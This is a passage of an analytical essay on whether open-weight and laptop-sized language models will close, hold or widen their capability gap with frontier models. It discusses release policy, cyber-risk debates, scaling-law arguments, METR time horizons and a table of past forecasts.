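If open-weight models catch up within months, rules that apply only to the leading closed developers can only briefly delay public access to a capability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks did not seem to cover open models.

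Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with developers allowed to open a model further only after showing that they can manage the risks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on a set of agentic biology tests, similarly proposes that widely available models lack the most easily misused abilities and that accredited researchers keep access to those abilities.

Limits on frontier developers can be worth having even if open-weight models gain each capability within months. The limits always cover the newest and most dangerous capabilities, and at AISI's doubling rate, a five-month lead means frontier models can complete tasks about twice as long as open-weight models can. Extending the rules to open-weight models would require agreement between countries, since the leading open-weight models come from China. If only some developers followed the rules, their models would leave the market,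 but the capability would still be available in other models.

### The case for private models

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that open models balance attack and defence. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He expected more incidents, with risk accelerating rather than jumping suddenly, and saw little public evidence of change in the month after GLM-5.3's release.

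Local models also help defenders. A company that cannot send its source code to a cloud service can check it with a model on a laptop, as SRLabs did. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware group can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Lambert became "nervous" about his position after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, though he largely stood by it. The argument from balance is also weaker in biology, where no software update can remove a vulnerability. If the optimistic view proves wrong for a particular model, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

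## Will the gap close, hold or widen?

Local models will probably catch up with frontier models on tasks with a maximum score, and stay behind on tasks that can always be made longer or harder. If current trends continue, models that run on a gaming graphics card will stay about a year behind, and the gap in points will grow whenever frontier progress speeds up. One forecast predicted that the best open-weight model of any size would match the frontier on 3 December 2026, but it was about three months behind on that day.

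### The argument that small budgets catch up

A cheaply trained model may end up almost as good as an expensive one, because extra computing power brings less and less improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, build this argument on four premises:

- The loss, or prediction error, falls ever more slowly as training computation grows.
- Better chips and algorithms help everyone. Each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much.
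- Frontier developers also multiply their spending by 3.57 each year, while the developer of a "meek" model spends a constant $1,000.
- The loss is a fair guide to what a model can do.

Their loss curve is

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

where C is the number of training operations, adjusted for better algorithms. No model can get below 1.7, and a tenfold increase in C removes 30% of the loss above that floor.

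Both developers start by spending $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. C then grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer (1.4 × 2.8) and 14-fold a year for the frontier developer (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57).

| Years | Frontier's advantage in computation | Meek loss | Frontier loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 3 | 45-fold | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580-fold | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
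| 10 | 340,000-fold | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 110-billion-fold | 1.712 | 1.700 | 0.012 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier's advantage in computation keeps growing. The timing depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

The last premise is the weakest. Gundlach and colleagues support it by showing that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap in scores also grows and then shrinks. On tasks that need several right answers in a row, frontier models keep their advantage for longer. The paper also calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens is about 2.65 ÷ the difference in loss. That is 13 tokens when the difference is largest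 and 220 after 20 years, which is still only a long paragraph.

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own output. Such models can go beyond imitating human writing, but the floor of 1.7 applies only to predicting a fixed body of text.

The argument also fits local models imperfectly, because a laptop owner has a fixed amount of memory rather than a fixed training budget. A second version of the model covers users who spend a fixed sum per token on inference. It assumes that each year this sum can run the equivalent of a model nine times as large, which would normally take 81 times the computation to train. Together with better algorithms, that multiplies C by about 230 a year, so these users soon catch up with the frontier. But the ninefold figure comes from falling prices for hosted models, which don't give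 a laptop more memory.

Gundlach and colleagues found that hosted models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged with the best models on MMLU-Pro. When they grouped models by parameter count, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, although the data were sparse. They expect the gap for 7B models to peak around 2027, counting from 2023 as the year when such models were state of the art. That starting date is doubtful, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. With an earlier starting date, the gap should have begun to shrink by now.

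### Scores with and without a ceiling

Some of the same researchers later narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether the gap closes depends on the measure of performance. It calls a measure "meek" if the performance gap between two exponentially growing budgets eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both models approach the limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). To see why, suppose that C grows by a factor of b each year for the frontier and a for the meek model, from the same start. After t years, the gap in log C is

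t × log(b ÷ a)

which grows forever. Taking the logarithm again gives a gap that settles at a constant:

log(log b ÷ log a)

The gap is permanent on any measure that grows at least this fast, assuming the growth is reasonably smooth. The ECI seems to be one such measure, since Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that it rises linearly with log C. The ECI gap would then keep widening as long as frontier developers increase their spending faster than others.

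The METR time horizon shows how one trend can produce both results. In Fogelson and colleagues' example, the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months. The meek model starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Its chance of completing a task is

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^0.86)

This is 50% for a task as long as the horizon and 80% for one a fifth as long. The constants give these values:

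| Start of | Frontier horizon | Meek horizon | Frontier success on a one-hour task | Meek success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 minutes | 19 minutes | 46% | 27% |
| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 87% | 53% |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8.3 hours | 99% | 86% |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 217 hours | over 99% | 99% |

On the one-hour task, the difference grows to more than 30 points in 2027 and almost disappears by 2035. Over the same period, the difference in time horizon grows from half an hour to more than 120,000 hours. Fogelson and colleagues call these numbers stylised estimates, not forecasts.

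Both measures can matter to the same person. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour would eventually see little difference between the two models, but would always prefer the frontier model when handing over a month's work. Chess has already reached this point. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so a stronger program no longer helps against people, though it still wins against other programs.

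In the example, a model that advances at 55% of the frontier's speed also falls another 5.4 months behind every year, even while the difference in loss shrinks. At that rate, a lag that began in March 2023 would have reached about 18 months by August 2026. Qwen3.8 27B, released that August, was 5 to 12 months behind, depending on the index. Developers of local models have therefore done better than the meek model, probably because they increased their budgets. But extra training text helps a small model less and less, so larger budgets may not keep the lag steady indefinitely.

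The gap will shrink if revenue stops paying for exponential growth in computation, and it will widen if frontier developers keep their best methods secret. Such secrets may become more valuable because AI now does part of the research. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. Cloutier and colleagues, however, expect other laboratories to keep working out the key advances, as they did with reasoning models.

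### What could hold local models back

Memory is the most visible limit, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* expects the 128 GB maximum of Apple's laptops to be the harder constraint from now on. But if the densing law holds, doubling the memory gains only about 3.5 months. If Apple had doubled the maximum every two years since 2023, its laptops would be about five months further ahead. High prices for gaming cards and memory chips mainly limit how many people can run the best local models, not how good those models are.

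A model can store only a small number of facts per parameter. This limit is firmer, and better training has done little to raise it. Local models can compensate with web search, but not offline.

Frontier models may also grow. A forum estimate in *claude mythos 3 capabilities and additions* assumes that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, and that data centres will be able to serve models with 30 to 70 trillion as efficiently by 2028 or 2029. Under the densing law, that growth would put a local model of fixed size another 6 to 10 months behind. Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos, so the 10 trillion figure is a guess.

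Restrictions on distillation could slow the Chinese developers behind many of the best local models. Huxiu lists these restrictions among the obstacles those developers face, along with limits on chip exports. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects that changes in distillation, including new regulation, will not be decisive. Restrictions may affect small models even less, because a company such as Alibaba can distill them from its own larger model.

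Developers could also stop publishing weights. *clickyquack's shortform* gives two reasons why this might happen in China. Companies may keep their strongest models private as training costs rise, especially if others resell them, and the government may start to worry about what the models can do. So far, releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 12 days after announcing it, and Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. Both are far too large for consumer hardware, but developers of small models can use large open-weight models as teachers.

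Holding back frontier models narrows the published gap, because it gives local models time to catch up with what the public can use. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index with 60 points but was temporarily unavailable, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The best open-weight models of any size scored 44. That was 16 points behind Fable 5, but only 12 behind Claude Opus 4.8, the best model available to customers.

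### The forecast for 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) bases its prediction on how long ago frontier models had reached the Intelligence Index score of the best open-weight model of any size, measured around June 2026. This lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reaches zero on 3 December 2026.

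Dborin, the founder of Doubleword, did not take the date entirely seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags grew moderately.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index at the time with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, then two days old, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 19 points.

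The line failed partly because it started near a high point. In yaroslavvb's similar data, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was down to 3.4 months by June 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no such trend:

| Open-weight model (all need a server) | Release | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
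| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

A straight-line projection also doesn't account for new frontier releases. For the lag to reach zero and stay there, an open-weight model would have to match the best model in public use and then keep up as frontier developers released new ones. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average after late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the previous era. They describe a cycle in which the gap jumps at the start of each era and then gradually narrows.

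The autumn of 2026 followed that pattern on a small scale. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week of Kimi's weights coming out. Huxiu reports that the gap between the best Chinese and the best American models grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, though this is not a comparison of open and closed models. Huxiu's longer comparison, which gives a gap of 4 points in January, mixes two versions of the index.

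On some tests, open-weight models had already caught up. Amazon (2026) reports these scores for Ergo and three other models on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and on tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of training:

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
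| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Both open-weight models lead on DeepSWE but trail by at least 15 points on the held-out tasks. Amazon's choice of those tasks would be expected to favour Ergo, so the closed models' lead on them is more convincing. The results also fit Interconnects' view that open-weight developers keep pace on established benchmarks while closed models are more robust in general use.

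Even if the forecast had been correct, little would have changed for people with a laptop or gaming card. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* lists the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1,500 GB, or 12 times the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro.

### Claude Fable 5 on a 16 GB device

Pateder forecasts in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that an open-weight model small enough for a device with 16 GB of memory will match Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks by early 2029. Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, which would mean mid-2029 to early 2030.

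On benchmarks, the early 2029 date looks reasonable and perhaps cautious. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, level with Claude Fable 5, and K2 Horizon 7B, the best model for a 16 GB laptop, scored 256 in early December. To close that gap by then, laptop models would have to gain about 67 points in 26 months. The frontier gained about 45 points in the six months after Claude Fable 5 came out.

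Two rough methods give dates on either side of the forecast:

- Models for 16 GB laptops are about 20 months behind the frontier. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so a constant lag would mean February 2028.
- If Claude Fable 5 has 10 trillion parameters, the forum estimate for Mythos, an 8B model is 10.3 halvings smaller. At 3.5 months each, that takes 36 months, until June 2029.

Pateder also assumes devices do not improve, and calls this conservative. But laptops have become more expensive, so fewer people than Pateder expects may be able to afford the same hardware.

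Another assumption is that open-weight models of any size are about four months behind. That matches Epoch AI's estimate, but *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. A lag that long would move the date to the second half of 2029.

Factual recall is the hardest capability to match. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly. Even Gemma 4 31B, which needs more than 16 GB of memory, answered only 20% correctly on a slightly harder version. A model on a 16 GB device could reach the same average score by doing better on other tests, but it would still need web search to be a full substitute.

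### The record of other forecasts

solresol, a blogger who admits to being too conservative in past predictions, published a timetable in July 2026. It has capabilities reaching open-weight models 4 to 8 months after the frontier, gaming cards after 14 to 28 months and ordinary office computers after 26 to 40. It predicts that open-weight models capable of cyber warfare will arrive between April and August 2027. The UK's AI Security Institute found one comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at hacking in November 2026, at least five months early.

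Another forecast from 2026 looks too cautious. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match the much larger GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. By August, Qwen3.8 27B had come within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. But on the index's harder version 5, Qwen3.8 27B trails GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, by 12 points, so a match may still take most of the 18 months.

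| Forecast | Source | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model of any size draws level with the frontier | Dborin | 3 December 2026 | failed, about 3 months behind |
| Open-weight model of any size is capable of cyber warfare | solresol | April to August 2027 | probably met early |
| 128 GB laptop scores 75 on Intelligence Index 4.0 | *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* | May 2027 | hard to check, since newer versions have replaced 4.0 |
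| Gap for 7B models begins to shrink | Gundlach and colleagues | about 2027 | open |
| RTX 5090 matches GLM-5.2 | Osman | about the end of 2027 | nearly met on one index |
| Gaming card runs a Mythos-class model | solresol | 2028, perhaps 2029 | open |
| 16 GB device matches Claude Fable 5 | Pateder | early 2029 | open |
| Ordinary office computers match Claude Fable 5 | solresol | September to November 2029 | open |

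Few of these forecasts have come due. Among those that have, smaller or open-weight models tended to reach a fixed level of ability sooner than predicted, but the gap did not close by the predicted date. Rapid improvement in both open-weight and frontier models would explain both errors.

### Signs that would tell the outcomes apart

The clearest test is how long a model that runs on a gaming card takes to match Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. If the lag stays at 12 to 16 months, that would happen between November 2027 and March 2028. The comparison has to use both models' Progress Index scores from the same day.

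| Observation | Closing | Holding | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gaming-card model matches Claude Fable 5.2 | before mid-2027 | late 2027 to early 2028 | after mid-2028 |
| Model size needed for a fixed score | halves faster than every 3.5 months | halves about every 3.5 months | halves more slowly |
| Size and training budgets of frontier models | stop growing | grow about as fast as those of local models | grow faster than those of local models |
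| METR time horizon, frontier ÷ local | falls | stays about the same | rises |
| Success on a fixed set of private tasks | local models catch up | local models catch up slowly | local models stay far behind |

The last row requires a set of tasks that stays the same for several years, since replacing easy tasks with harder ones reopens the gap. Even then, the results would not be enough to answer the question, because scores on any fixed set may converge while the time horizons diverge. METR would have to test local models directly to show that divergence.

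If the ratio between the horizons stays constant, the difference in hours still grows as both horizons lengthen. At a ratio of 16, the low end of the current estimate, a frontier model's horizon is 16 hours when the local model's is one hour, and 160 hours when the local model's is 10.
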